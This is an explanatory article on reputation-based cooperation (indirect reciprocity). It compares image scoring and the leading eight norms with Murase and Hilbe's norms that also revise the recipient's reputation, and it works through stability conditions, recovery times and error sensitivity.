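# Revising the recipient's reputation in reputation-based cooperation: what forgiveness gains and what it costs

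## How does reputation keep cooperation going?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that rests on reputation. One person gives something up to help another, other people see it or hear about it, and one of them later helps the helper. The first two people need never meet again, whereas in direct reciprocity the same two people trade favours. Biologists study indirect reciprocity because humans, unlike bees or ants, cooperate a great deal with non-relatives. Economists study it because more and more trade takes place between strangers. On the auction site eBay, for example, the buyer and seller rate each other after a sale, and anyone thinking of dealing with them can look up the ratings.

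Every mathematical model of this process needs a rule for changing reputations. In most models, the rule changes only the reputation of the person who chose whether to help. A community could also revise the reputation of the recipient, the person who was helped or refused. The effect of doing so is easier to understand after seeing how cooperation survives, and sometimes fails, when the community judges only the person who made the choice.

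### The donation game

The models all use the same game. Two members of a large population are chosen at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate, paying a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or defect by refusing to help, in which case neither player gains or loses anything. The recipient makes no decision.

If c = 1 and b = 3, Alice loses 1 by helping Bob, and he gains 3. If she refuses, she keeps what she had. This is true whoever Bob is, so a donor who considers only her own payoff refuses in a single meeting without further consequences. Yet everyone would do better if everyone helped. When two players each get one turn as donor, they finish with 2 apiece if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper finishes with −1 and the other with 3. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) point out in their review of the field, *Evolution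 of Indirect Reciprocity*, that this is the payoff structure of the prisoner's dilemma.

Modellers of indirect reciprocity assume that each player acts many times but practically never meets the same partner twice. If Alice helps Bob, he will therefore almost never get the chance to help her in return. Whatever makes helping worthwhile for Alice has to come from third parties, and they can reward her only if they know something about her.

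### Social norms

Donors know the recipient's reputation, which in the simplest models is either good (G) or bad (B). A social norm consists of an action rule, which determines whom a donor helps, and one or more assessment rules, which determine how reputations change after an interaction.

In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) write P(X, Y) for the chance that a donor with reputation X before the interaction helps a recipient with reputation Y. The donor rule, R1(X, Y, A), is the chance that this donor counts as good after taking action A, which is either C (cooperate) or D (defect). In most norms, all these chances are 0 or 1.

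Suppose Alice is good, Bob is bad, and Alice is randomly chosen as the donor. Her community's action rule has P(G, B) = 0, so she refuses to help him. The community then judges her using R1(G, B, D), the entry for a good donor who refuses a bad recipient. If it is 1, Alice stays good and the next donor she meets will help her. If it is 0, she becomes bad for the same refusal, and the next donor may turn her away. Much of the early debate about indirect reciprocity was, in effect, about the value of this entry.

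Under public assessment, everyone shares the same opinion of each player. In the standard version, a single observer watches the interaction and everyone else adopts that observer's verdict. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a central authority handing out reputations. The classic results assume public assessment, which is much easier to analyse than private assessment. Under private assessment, each observer forms an opinion independently, so Carol may think Alice is good while Dan thinks she is bad. These disagreements can spread and undermine cooperation.

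### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the best-known early norm. Each player has a score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player with strategy k helps anyone whose score is at least k. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each player had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation, as donor or recipient, and left offspring in proportion to payoff. After 166 generations every player followed k = 0, helping anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused. Cooperation evolved without any two players needing to meet again.

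In a version with two labels, a player is good after helping and bad after refusing, whoever the recipient was. Cooperation can be stable only if q, the probability of knowing another player's reputation, exceeds c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, donors must know the reputations of more than a third of the players they meet.

But when Nowak and Sigmund let offspring occasionally adopt a new strategy at random, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. While everyone was cooperating, selection did not act against players who helped everybody, so they drifted in among the discriminating players. Once there were enough of them, defectors could live off their help and spread, until discriminating players pushed the defectors back.

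The weakness of image scoring is its entry for Alice, R1(G, B, D) = 0, which makes a donor bad for rightly refusing a bad player. Discriminating players therefore damage their own reputations by carrying out the punishment on which everyone's cooperation depends. Nowak and Sigmund noted this loss of score themselves. Roberts (2015) observes in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that the alternative is no better, because giving to defectors erodes cooperation.

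Mistakes make matters much worse, and the models allow for two kinds. An implementation error occurs when a donor means to help but fails, by accident or for lack of resources. An assessment error occurs when the community gives a player the opposite of the reputation the norm calls for. Under public assessment, everyone then shares the wrong opinion.

A single implementation error is enough to start a chain under image scoring. Alice means to help Carol, fails, and becomes bad. Dan meets Alice, refuses her as he should, and becomes bad too. Whoever meets Dan refuses him, and so on. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, gives an equation that shows where this ends. Let h be the share of good players and ε the chance that a willing donor fails to help. A donor comes out good only by helping, which takes a good recipient and no slip, so donors come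 out good with probability (1 − ε)h. If the share is to settle down, this has to equal h:

(1 − ε)h = h

For any slip rate ε above zero, the only solution is h = 0, so a population made up only of such players ends with everyone having a bad reputation and nobody helping.

The other requirement is that the norm be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare player who acts differently earns less than those who follow it. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot sustain cooperation once the model includes errors. Murase and Hilbe have since proved that no first-order norm, which judges donors by their action alone, can both be evolutionarily stable and keep a population fully cooperative, however rare the errors. Under such a norm, a donor gains just as much reputation by helping a bad recipient as by helping a good one. The donor therefore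 does best to help everybody if that gain is worth more than c and nobody if it is worth less, so no ratio of b to c makes it strictly best to help the good and refuse the bad.

### Justified refusal and the leading eight

Taking the recipient's reputation into account fixes this problem. A good donor should lose their good reputation for refusing to help a good recipient, but not for refusing a bad one, since that refusal is justified, so R1(G, G, D) = 0 but R1(G, B, D) = 1. Robert Sugden proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986, well before the image-scoring model. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable in the same setting where image scoring fails.

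Standing is only one way of filling in the table of judgements. Second-order norms judge a donor by the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, and third-order norms also use the donor's previous reputation. With two labels and two actions, a third-order norm must cover eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible donor rules. Combining these with the 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules gives 4,096 combinations. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined all of them under public assessment, with both kinds of error. They found eight norms that can keep cooperation both high and stable, now known as the leading eight.

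In a second paper, *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) asked what the eight norms have in common. They concluded that successful norms are nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Murase and Hilbe restate this as four principles, each of which fixes particular entries.

First, good donors help good recipients and stay good, which keeps cooperation going. Second, a donor who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad, which identifies the donor as a defector. Without this second rule, anyone could refuse to help, save the cost of helping, c, and keep a good reputation.

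The third principle is to punish without blame. A good donor refuses to help a bad recipient and keeps a good reputation. If good players helped bad ones, nobody would have a reason to earn a good reputation. The donor must also avoid blame for refusing, because otherwise the chain of refusals that ruins image scoring would start again.

The fourth is recovery by apology. A bad donor who meets a good recipient should help, and becomes good by doing so. Murase and Hilbe call this "apology and forgiveness", but the bad player has to earn the forgiveness by helping, which reduces its own payoff by c.

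These principles leave three of the eight situations open, which is why there are eight norms (2³). The table shows the donor's reputation after each situation. "Either" marks the situations where the leading eight differ.

| Donor | Recipient | Donor's action | Entry | All leading eight | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | R1(G, G, C) | good | good | good |
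| good | good | refuses | R1(G, G, D) | bad | bad | bad |
| good | bad | helps | R1(G, B, C) | either | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuses | R1(G, B, D) | good | good | good |
| bad | good | helps | R1(B, G, C) | good | good | good |
| bad | good | refuses | R1(B, G, D) | bad | bad | bad |
| bad | bad | helps | R1(B, B, C) | either | good | bad |
| bad | bad | refuses | R1(B, B, D) | either | good | good |

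Of the eight norms, only simple standing and stern judging are second-order. They share an action rule, which is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones whatever one's own reputation. Under stern judging, a donor also becomes bad by helping a bad recipient, whereas under simple standing the only way to become bad is to refuse a good one. Under both norms, a bad player can become good by refusing another bad player, which Sigmund finds rather odd. This matters little as long as nearly everyone is good, because two bad players then seldom meet.

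Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named stern judging in *Stern-Judging*, which simulated competition between the norms of 64 tribes, each with 64 members. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's norm then shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging became the dominant norm whichever form of conflict they assumed. Pacheco and colleagues attributed this to its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and a single good move is enough to restore a reputation. Their simulations relied on public reputations, though, and Sigmund's review describes how badly stern judging does without them.

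All eight norms are evolutionarily stable whenever b exceeds c, provided errors are rare. To see roughly why, suppose Alice refuses to help a good recipient, saving c, and then goes back to following the norm. Her reputation is bad until she is next a donor and helps someone. She is equally likely to be chosen as a donor or a recipient, so on average she will be a recipient once before then, and will get nothing instead of b. She therefore saves c but loses b on average, which leaves her worse off when b exceeds c.

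Stability in this sense applies only to the action rule. A group that acts on the same reputations but follows a different action rule will lose out. Sigmund warns that it is a separate question whether a group with a different assessment rule would also lose out. The model of public assessment does not cover this question, because everyone in it uses the same assessment rule.

People may not reason this way. To tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, an observer has to know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on the reputations of the recipient's own earlier partners, and so on back. In the models, public labels provide this information, but real observers may have no such labels. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund describe experiments in which players who saw the full history took longer to decide but behaved much like players who saw only the recipient's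 score. Players who had justifiably refused a defector tended to give more in the next round, apparently to make up for a refusal they did not expect others to excuse. These findings suggest that justified refusal comes less easily to people than to the players in the models. They do not refute the leading eight, because that result concerns which norms can last rather than how people behave.

### The recipient's unchanged reputation

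Image scoring and the leading eight differ in how they update the reputation of Alice, the donor, but none of them updates the reputation of Bob, the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund write of their 1998 model, "The image score of a recipient does not change." The same is true of all of Ohtsuki and Iwasa's 4,096 combinations, and Murase and Hilbe note that later work kept this feature.

So when Alice refuses Bob, the community updates her reputation but not his. Bob's reputation may be bad because he cheated, because he meant to help and failed, or because an observer misread him. In each case he goes without the benefit b. Because his reputation is still bad, later donors will refuse him too, until he is randomly chosen as donor and can regain a good reputation by helping.

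## In what ways can a recipient's reputation be revised?

In Murase and Hilbe's model, the community judges both players after each interaction, using a donor rule, R1, for the donor and a recipient rule, R2, for the recipient. R2(X, Y, A) is the chance that a recipient with reputation Y counts as good after a donor with reputation X takes action A towards them. Both rules use the players' reputations from before the interaction.

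When Alice, who is good, refuses to help Bob, who is bad, the community uses R1(G, B, D) to set Alice's new reputation and R2(G, B, D) to set Bob's. If R2(G, B, D) is 0, Bob stays bad and the next donor will probably refuse him too. If it is 1, Bob still gets no help this time, but his reputation becomes good and the next donor will help him.

The older models are a special case of this one, in which R2 is 1 for every recipient who was already good and 0 for every recipient who was already bad, whatever the donor did. The drawback of allowing other values is that the community can then misjudge recipients as well as donors. Murase and Hilbe give these two kinds of error separate rates.

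### The eight entries

R2 has eight entries because the donor and the recipient each have two possible reputations and the donor has two possible actions. For each entry, the table gives a plausible everyday interpretation of assigning the recipient a good reputation and of assigning a bad one.

| Donor | Recipient | Donor's action | Entry | If the recipient comes out good | If the recipient comes out bad |
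|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | R2(G, G, C) | accepting help is harmless | accepting help uses up a good name |
| good | good | refuses | R2(G, G, D) | sympathy for the victim | suspicion of the victim |
| good | bad | helps | R2(G, B, C) | credit for being helped | help does not clear a bad name |
| good | bad | refuses | R2(G, B, D) | a clean slate after punishment | the bad name lasts until the player earns a good one |
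| bad | good | helps | R2(B, G, C) | accepting help is harmless, whoever gives it | guilt by association |
| bad | good | refuses | R2(B, G, D) | sympathy for the victim | suspicion of the victim |
| bad | bad | helps | R2(B, B, C) | credit for being helped, whoever helps | help from a bad donor counts for nothing |
| bad | bad | refuses | R2(B, B, D) | a clean slate, whoever refuses | the bad name lasts |

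Murase and Hilbe were partly motivated by experimental evidence that people sympathise with the victims of a defector. With only two labels, however, sympathy cannot improve a good victim's reputation, so R2(G, G, D) = 1 has the same effect as leaving it alone. Sympathy changes a label only when the recipient was bad, and then it has the same effect as a clean slate, the idea that Bob has made up for his bad reputation by going without help, so the two motives are indistinguishable in the model.

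Suspicion works in the opposite direction. A bystander who sees Alice refuse Carol may infer that Carol already had a bad reputation. This inference makes little sense under public assessment, where the bystander already knows Carol's reputation. It makes more sense if bystanders have their own opinions and are unsure of them, because they can learn Alice's opinion from her refusal.

The same is true of credit for being helped. Yukari Jessica Tham, a social psychologist who led a study announced by Kobe University (2026), explains that people who see someone receive help may infer that the recipient deserves it, or at least that the helper thinks so. Her team combined credit with suspicion in a rule called recipient image scoring, under which whoever receives help becomes good and whoever is refused becomes bad. The team designed the rule for communities whose members disagree about each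 other. Tham also warns that judging people this way could contribute to exclusion or bullying, if people treat someone badly simply because others do.

Being helped could also lower the recipient's reputation, much as paying for help leaves her with less money. *The Devil's Dung?* (2025), which models money as a way of sustaining cooperation, notes that reputation models leave the recipient's score unchanged, whereas with money the recipient pays when she is helped. In a model with two labels, the closest equivalent to payment is R2(G, G, C) = 0, under which Carol loses her good reputation when she accepts help.

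Some theorists would not revise the recipient's reputation at all. In *Rating rules in the helping game*, Marietta Leina, Patel and colleagues (2025) looked for rating rules that express defensible principles about who deserves help. The group includes Robert Sugden, who first proposed standing. They hold the recipient's rating fixed by definition, and they interpret ratings in two ways. A rating may record moral desert, in which case a person's moral status should change only through their own choices. Or a good rating may mark membership of a club of people who help each other, which people should join or leave voluntarily. Forgiving Bob because Alice refused him violates both principles, since Bob has made no choice.

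This fairness objection is weaker when the community makes mistakes. If an observer misread Bob's last action, Bob did not choose his bad reputation either, and leaving it unchanged is also unfair to him. Murase and Hilbe checked every possible rule to answer a separate question, whether revising the recipient's reputation would help or harm cooperation.

### Searching all the norms

A norm in the model has four entries in its action rule, eight in its donor rule and eight in its recipient rule. If each of these 20 entries is either 0 or 1, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 norms. The labels "good" and "bad" have no meaning in the model beyond the way players use them, so swapping them throughout a norm gives a norm that leads to the same behaviour. Counting each pair of equivalent norms once leaves 524,800, slightly more than half the total because the swap leaves 1,024 norms unchanged.

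For each norm, Murase and Hilbe assumed that everyone followed it and that each kind of error occurred once in a thousand times. They then calculated how many players would have a good reputation in the long run and how often donors would help. They discarded any norm under which donors helped less than 98% of the time. For the rest, they compared the payoff of a player following the norm with that of a rare player using each of the 15 other possible action rules, and recorded the values of b/c at which the follower earned more than all of them.

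Only 2,944 norms, about one in 180, were both fully cooperative (in the limit of rare errors) and evolutionarily stable for some range of b/c. If the recipient's reputation never changes, just 24 norms meet both conditions. These are the leading eight and 16 others that forgive bad donors without an apology and require b to be more than twice c.

Most of the increase from 24 to 2,944 norms comes from entries in the recipient rule that don't affect whether a norm qualifies. Each of the 2,944 norms has five such entries, and each entry can take either of two values. This multiplies the count by 2⁵ = 32, so there are only 92 distinct norms if those entries are ignored. The number of norms of a given type also doesn't indicate how likely a real community is to adopt one.

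The results are quite different when observers form their own opinions. Tham's team searched a similarly large set of norms under that assumption and found 61 that were highly cooperative and stable, all of which revise the recipient's reputation in some way.

### Why some entries are fixed

R2(G, G, C) has to be 1 in all 2,944 norms, which means that a good recipient stays good after a good donor helps them. Nearly every interaction in a cooperative population is of this kind. If accepting help gave the recipient a bad reputation, each act of cooperation would create a bad player, and the population could never stay good. This rules out the money-like rule.

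The other restriction concerns what happens after a mistake. Suppose that everyone is good except Bob, and that the norm, like the leading eight, requires bad donors to help good recipients. In his next interaction, Bob is equally likely to be the recipient or the donor.

If he is the recipient, he meets a good donor, who refuses him. The expected number of good players in that pair is then R1(G, B, D) + R2(G, B, D). If he is the donor, he helps a good recipient, and the expected number of good players in the pair is R1(B, G, C) + R2(B, G, C). Before the interaction, there was one good player in the pair in either case, which makes two across the two cases. Bad reputations die out only if the total afterwards is higher:

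[R1(G, B, D) + R1(B, G, C)] + [R2(G, B, D) + R2(B, G, C)] > 2

The leading eight all have R1(G, B, D) = 1 and R1(B, G, C) = 1, which already add up to 2. A norm that uses one of their donor rules therefore needs at least one of R2(G, B, D) and R2(B, G, C) to be 1.

If both are 0, bad reputations accumulate. When a donor refuses to help Bob, who is bad, Bob stays bad. When Bob helps Carol, he becomes good, but she becomes bad because she accepted help from a bad person. Either way there is still one bad player, and each new mistake adds another.

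Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, analysed this borderline case in a closely related model, where each interaction changes the reputation of either the donor or the recipient. They found that bad reputations then disappear only when two bad players meet, which is rare. Errors at a rate μ reduce cooperation by an amount on the order of √μ instead of μ. With one error in 10,000 interactions, √μ is one in 100, which is 100 times larger than μ.

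The five free entries describe situations that seldom arise when nearly everyone is good and follows the norm. R2(B, B, C) and R2(B, B, D) apply only when two bad players meet. The other three, R2(G, G, D), R2(G, B, C) and R2(B, G, D), apply only when a donor breaks the action rule, whether by mistake or on purpose.

R2(G, G, D) sets the new reputation of a good recipient who has been cheated by a good donor. It does not affect whether cooperation is stable, because the cheat's payoff depends on the cheat's own reputation. A community can therefore assign victims either a good or a bad reputation. If it assigns them a bad one, however, accidents do more harm, because a donor who fails to help by mistake leaves two bad players behind instead of one.

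### Norms built on the leading eight

The two restricted entries divide the variants of the leading eight into three classes. Each class contains 8 × 32 = 256 norms, since any of the eight donor rules can be combined with any of the 32 settings of the five free entries. The last row of the table is a separate family, L′, which has a different donor rule.

| Donor rule | R2(G, B, D) | R2(B, G, C) | Number of norms | Stable when b/c exceeds |
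|---|---|---|---|---|
| leading eight | 0 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| leading eight | 1 | 0 | 256 | 2 |
| leading eight | 1 | 1 | 256 | 2 |
| L′ | 1 | 1 | 128 | 2 |

In the first, unforgiving class, a bad recipient stays bad when a good donor refuses to help them. The original leading eight belong to this class because one of the 32 possible settings leaves every recipient's reputation unchanged. Any norm that combines one of their donor rules with recipient image scoring also belongs to it. The 256 norms in this class are the only ones of the 2,944 that are stable whenever b exceeds c.

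The other two classes are forgiving. Glaubitz and Fu describe R2(G, B, D) = 1 as "forgiveness without apologizing", since Bob becomes good again without helping anyone. The stability threshold rises to 2 because this forgiveness also benefits a cheat, who then has less to lose by cheating.

The two forgiving classes differ in whether they assign guilt by association. In the second class, a good recipient who accepts help from a bad donor becomes bad, so when Bob makes amends by helping Carol, she becomes bad. This cancels out the advantage of forgiving Bob when he is refused help, and such a norm clears bad reputations no faster than the original leading eight. The third class also forgives Bob but leaves Carol's reputation good, and it recovers faster. Within this model, a community that forgives refused recipients therefore has no reason to penalize people for accepting help from a bad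 donor.

Glaubitz and Fu report a shorter list of 512 norms, all with donor rules from the leading eight and R2(B, G, C) = 1, which corresponds to the first and third classes. There is no reason under the counting argument to leave out the second class, since its four entries add up to 3, as in the first. Murase and Hilbe's search confirms that the second class's norms are stable.

Most of these rules are complicated because the verdict on the recipient can depend on the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's own. Murase and Hilbe found that only 20 of the 2,944 norms do not depend on the donor's previous reputation. Sixteen of them judge donors by simple standing or stern judging, half with forgiveness for refused recipients and half without. In these simpler norms, a good person who accepts help always stays good, so guilt by association cannot arise. The remaining four belong to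 L′.

In the 2,048 norms outside the table, a bad donor refuses even good recipients. All of these norms need b to be at least twice c, and many need it to be more than three times c.

### Cooperation without justified refusal

The L′ norms break one of the four principles behind the leading eight, that a good donor can punish a bad recipient without blame. Under L′, R1(G, B, D) = 0, so Alice, who is good, becomes bad if she refuses to help Bob, who is bad. She also becomes bad if she helps him. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses the name "shunning" for a norm that judges any action towards a bad recipient as bad. Since Alice becomes bad whatever she does, she refuses and saves the cost c.

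Image scoring also has R1(G, B, D) = 0, which in its case sets off a chain of refusals that ends with everyone bad. L′ avoids this by forgiving Bob. When Alice refuses him, she becomes bad but he becomes good, so there is still only one bad player. When the bad player is next chosen as a donor, he or she helps someone and becomes good, which leaves no bad players.

Forgiveness is essential here because R1(G, B, D) contributes nothing to the sum, so the total can exceed 2 only if R2(G, B, D) and R2(B, G, C) are both 1. Without forgiveness, each refusal would turn one bad player into two, which would cancel out the recoveries that come from helping.

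The stability of L′ also depends on Alice being unable to save her reputation by helping Bob. If she could, she would do better to help him whenever b was more than twice c, so a bad reputation would carry no penalty in exactly the range where L′ would otherwise be stable.

Cooperation can therefore be stable even if punishers are blamed, provided the community forgives the person punished. But L′ would be hard to defend as a moral code, because Alice loses her good name when she meets Bob, whatever she does. One of the axioms proposed by Marietta Leina and colleagues rules this out by requiring that a donor always have at least one action that preserves their current rating.

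## How does forgiving refused recipients help a community recover from mistakes?

Suppose Bea helps someone, but the observer mistakenly declares her bad. Assessment is public, so everybody now thinks she is bad. Suppose also that everyone else has a good reputation and nobody makes another mistake until she recovers. How long her recovery takes depends on whether the community forgives recipients after they are refused help.

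### Bea's recovery time

It is easiest to count in rounds, where a round is an interaction in which Bea takes part. She is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient, and her partner is good. If she is the donor, she helps, and she becomes good with probability R1(B, G, C). If she is the recipient, her partner refuses her, and she becomes good with probability R2(G, B, D). Her chance of recovering in any one round is therefore the average of these two entries. When an event has the same chance of happening in every round, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance, which gives the recovery time T in Murase and Hilbe's model:

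T = 2 / [R1(B, G, C) + R2(G, B, D)]

Under the leading eight, the first entry is 1 and the second is 0, so T = 2. Bea regains a good reputation only when she is next a donor and helps someone. On average she is the recipient in one of the two rounds, so a mistaken bad reputation leads to one refusal.

Under a forgiving recipient rule, both entries are 1 and T = 1. Bea's first round restores her good reputation whether she is the donor or the recipient. Half the time she is the recipient in that round and gets nothing, so the observer's mistake leads to half a refusal on average. If b = 3, she loses 3 on average under the leading eight and 1.5 under the forgiving rule. The cost of helping, c, does not affect this comparison, because she would have helped a good recipient anyway.

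Under the leading eight, Bea may be the recipient several times in a row before she gets a chance to help anyone, and she has a one in eight chance of at least three refusals. The forgiving rule limits her to one refusal, a difference that the averages don't show.

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) use a different method and find the same loss for the leading eight's two simplest norms, simple standing and stern judging. They compare the long-run payoffs of a player whose reputation is currently good and one whose reputation is currently bad. The difference is exactly b, or one lost benefit, however often observers misjudge people.

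The forgiving rule also clears a deliberate cheat in one round, which is why it needs b to be more than twice c.

### The share of good players

Bea's case involves one mistake in an otherwise good community. To follow a community in which many people are bad at once, Murase and Hilbe track h, the share of players with a good reputation. Let N(X, Y) be the expected number of good players in a pair after a donor with reputation X has met a recipient with reputation Y. This is the sum of the relevant R1 and R2 entries, adjusted for errors. Then h changes as follows:

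dh/dt = h² N(G, G) + h(1 − h)[N(G, B) + N(B, G)] + (1 − h)² N(B, B) − 2h

The first three terms give the expected number of good players in a pair after an interaction. They multiply the probability of each possible pair by the number of good players it produces. Both players are good with probability h², one is good and the other bad with probability h(1 − h) for each order, and both are bad with probability (1 − h)². The last term subtracts the expected number before the interaction, which is 2h. In one unit of time, each player is on average a donor once and a recipient once, so a unit of time is two rounds.

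Without errors, h returns to 1 under two conditions. The first is that h stays at 1 once it gets there, which requires N(G, G) = 2, so both players must stay good when one good player helps another. The second is that h rises when it is slightly below 1. If x is a small share of bad players, terms in x² are negligible and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −(S − 2)x

where S is the sum that had to exceed 2 when counting the good players in Bob's next interaction. It consists of two donor entries, R1(G, B, D) and R1(B, G, C), and two recipient entries, R2(G, B, D) and R2(B, G, C). The larger S is, the faster bad reputations disappear.

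S is 3 for the leading eight and 4 for a norm that forgives Bea after a refusal and lets people accept her help without getting a bad reputation. Bad reputations therefore disappear at rate 1 under the leading eight and at rate 2 under the forgiving norm. Suppose a faulty rating system suddenly gives 10% of the players a bad reputation. After two rounds per player on average, about 3.7% still have one under the leading eight, compared with 1.4% under the forgiving norm. Glaubitz and Fu found the same doubling in their model, from 1/2 to 1. Their rates are half as large because each interaction changes only one of the two reputations.

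With errors, new bad reputations keep appearing and h settles somewhat below 1. Murase and Hilbe show that it settles at the same level wherever it starts. The right-hand side of the equation is quadratic in h, positive at h = 0 and negative at h = 1, so it can equal zero only once in between. A community that follows one of these cooperative norms will therefore recover even if everyone's reputation becomes bad. This result applies to interactions between two people.

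### Refusals caused by one bad reputation

A bad reputation does more damage if it spreads. Murase and Hilbe use χ (chi) for the total number of refusals that one bad reputation causes, both directly and through any other bad reputations it leads to.

Bea herself accounts for T/2 refusals, since she is the recipient in half of her T rounds. While she is bad, there are two ways for her to make others bad. A donor who refuses her becomes bad with probability 1 − R1(G, B, D), and a recipient who accepts her help becomes bad with probability 1 − R2(B, G, C). Each situation arises T/2 times on average, so the number of people she makes bad is

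m = [2 − R1(G, B, D) − R2(B, G, C)] × T/2

Each of those people makes another m people bad, and so on. The total number of bad reputations, including Bea's, is 1 + m + m² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1. Each leads to T/2 refusals, so

χ = (T/2) / (1 − m) = 1 / (S − 2)

This is one divided by the rate at which bad reputations disappear. The table applies the formula to the norms that require bad donors to help good recipients.

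| Norm | T | Bad reputations in total | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| leading eight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| forgiving, without guilt by association | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| forgiving, with guilt by association | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L′ (blames donors for refusing bad recipients) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Bea recovers equally quickly under all three norms with T = 1. But guilt by association and L′ each produce a second bad reputation on average, which cancels the benefit of her quick recovery.

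Under the 16 stable norms that forgive bad donors without revising recipients' reputations, a bad donor should refuse to help, and regains a good reputation anyway. Bea still needs two rounds to recover, as under the leading eight, but both rounds now end in a refusal because she refuses others when she is the donor, so χ is 2. Requiring Bea to help someone to regain her good reputation, as the leading eight do, halves the damage from a mistake, and forgiving her when others refuse her halves it again.

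### Error sensitivity

A community's mistakes together lower the cooperation rate p, the share of interactions in which the donor helps. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the recipient gets nothing. Three kinds of error contribute to 1 − p: failed attempts to help (at rate μe), misjudged donors (μa1) and misjudged recipients (μa2).

Misjudging a donor or a recipient creates one bad player and therefore χ refusals. A failed attempt to help does more damage. If Alice means to help Carol and fails, Carol has already gone without help once. Alice becomes bad, and Carol may too, depending on how the community treats people whom a good donor has let down. The expected number of new bad players is 2 − R1(G, G, D) − R2(G, G, D), and each sets off χ further refusals. Adding everything up gives Murase and Hilbe's formula:

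1 − p ≈ (1 + [2 − R1(G, G, D) − R2(G, G, D)]χ) μe + χ μa1 + χ μa2

The formula assumes that errors are rare enough for the community to recover from one before the next occurs. Murase and Hilbe call their derivation heuristic, but they found that it agrees well with numerical solutions except when S is close to 2. They also found that the loss of cooperation stays proportional to the error rate up to a rate of about one in a hundred.

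Error sensitivity is this loss divided by the error rate when all three kinds of error are equally common. For the leading eight, χ = 1, Alice becomes bad, and Carol stays good, so the sensitivity is (1 + 1) + 1 + 1 = 4. The table shows the same calculation for other norms. The norm in the last row combines a leading-eight donor rule with recipient image scoring.

| Norm | From failed help | From misjudged donors | From misjudged recipients | Error sensitivity |
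|---|---|---|---|---|
| leading eight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| forgiving, Carol stays good | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| forgiving, Carol becomes bad | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| recipient image scoring | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

When each kind of error occurs once per thousand interactions, recipients go without help about four times per thousand under the leading eight norms, and two and a half or three times under the forgiving norms. Glaubitz and Fu get the same values from their own model when the donor's and recipient's reputations are equally likely to be revised.

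Recipient image scoring does worst because Alice's mistake gives both her and Carol a bad reputation, which each keeps until she helps someone. This applies only to public assessment, and the rule's designers intended it for a different setting.

### A fairer comparison

The figure of 4 includes errors in judging recipients. A community that never revises recipients' reputations cannot make such errors, so the term for them should not apply to the original leading eight. Murase and Hilbe set the rate of these errors, μa2, to zero when they describe the traditional model as a special case of theirs. But when they compare norms, they use the same rate for all three kinds of error, including for the original leading eight.

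Setting μa2 to zero in Murase and Hilbe's formula gives the original leading eight an error sensitivity of 3. They do not report this figure, but Glaubitz and Fu's formula gives the same value when only donors' reputations change. The forgiving norms still have to judge recipients, so their sensitivity remains 5/2 if Carol stays good and 3 if she becomes bad. Forgiveness therefore reduces the damage from errors by a sixth in the first case and not at all in the second, compared with three eighths and a quarter when the μa2 term is included.

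Forgiveness halves the damage from each misjudgement, but judging recipients as well as donors doubles the number of misjudgements. These effects cancel exactly, so most of the apparent advantage disappears. The remaining gain is faster recovery after a failed attempt to help, and giving Carol a bad reputation removes that too.

A calculation without the assumption of rare errors leads to the same conclusion. Take simple standing, and let μ be the rate of every kind of error that a community can make. If the community revises only donors, the equation used by Glynatsi and colleagues gives

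h = (1 − μ) / [1 + μ(1 − 2μ)]

For the forgiving version in which Carol stays good, Murase and Hilbe's equation gives

h = (1 − μ) / [1 + μ(1 − 2μ)/2]

A donor helps when the recipient is good and the donor makes no error, so the cooperation rate is (1 − μ)h. With one error in a hundred, the rate is 97.1% when the community revises only donors' reputations and 97.5% with forgiveness. With one error in ten, the rates are 75.0% and 77.9%. If the forgiving version makes Carol bad, its equation for h is the same as the donor-only one, so the two communities cooperate equally often at any error rate.

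These figures assume that the community misjudges recipients as often as donors, which need not be true. According to the formula for rare errors, if Carol stays good, forgiveness beats the original leading eight whenever μa2 is less than μe + μa1. If she becomes bad, μa2 has to be less than μa1 for forgiveness to do better.

There is some reason to expect few errors in judging recipients under the more lenient rule, because its simplest form makes every recipient good, whatever the donor did and whatever reputation either of them had before. An observer who misreads the donor's action would still judge the recipient correctly. If there were no errors in judging recipients, the error sensitivity would fall to 2, a third lower than under the original leading eight. A rule that makes a refused recipient bad lacks this protection, because the observer has to know whether the recipient was good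 beforehand and whether they got help.

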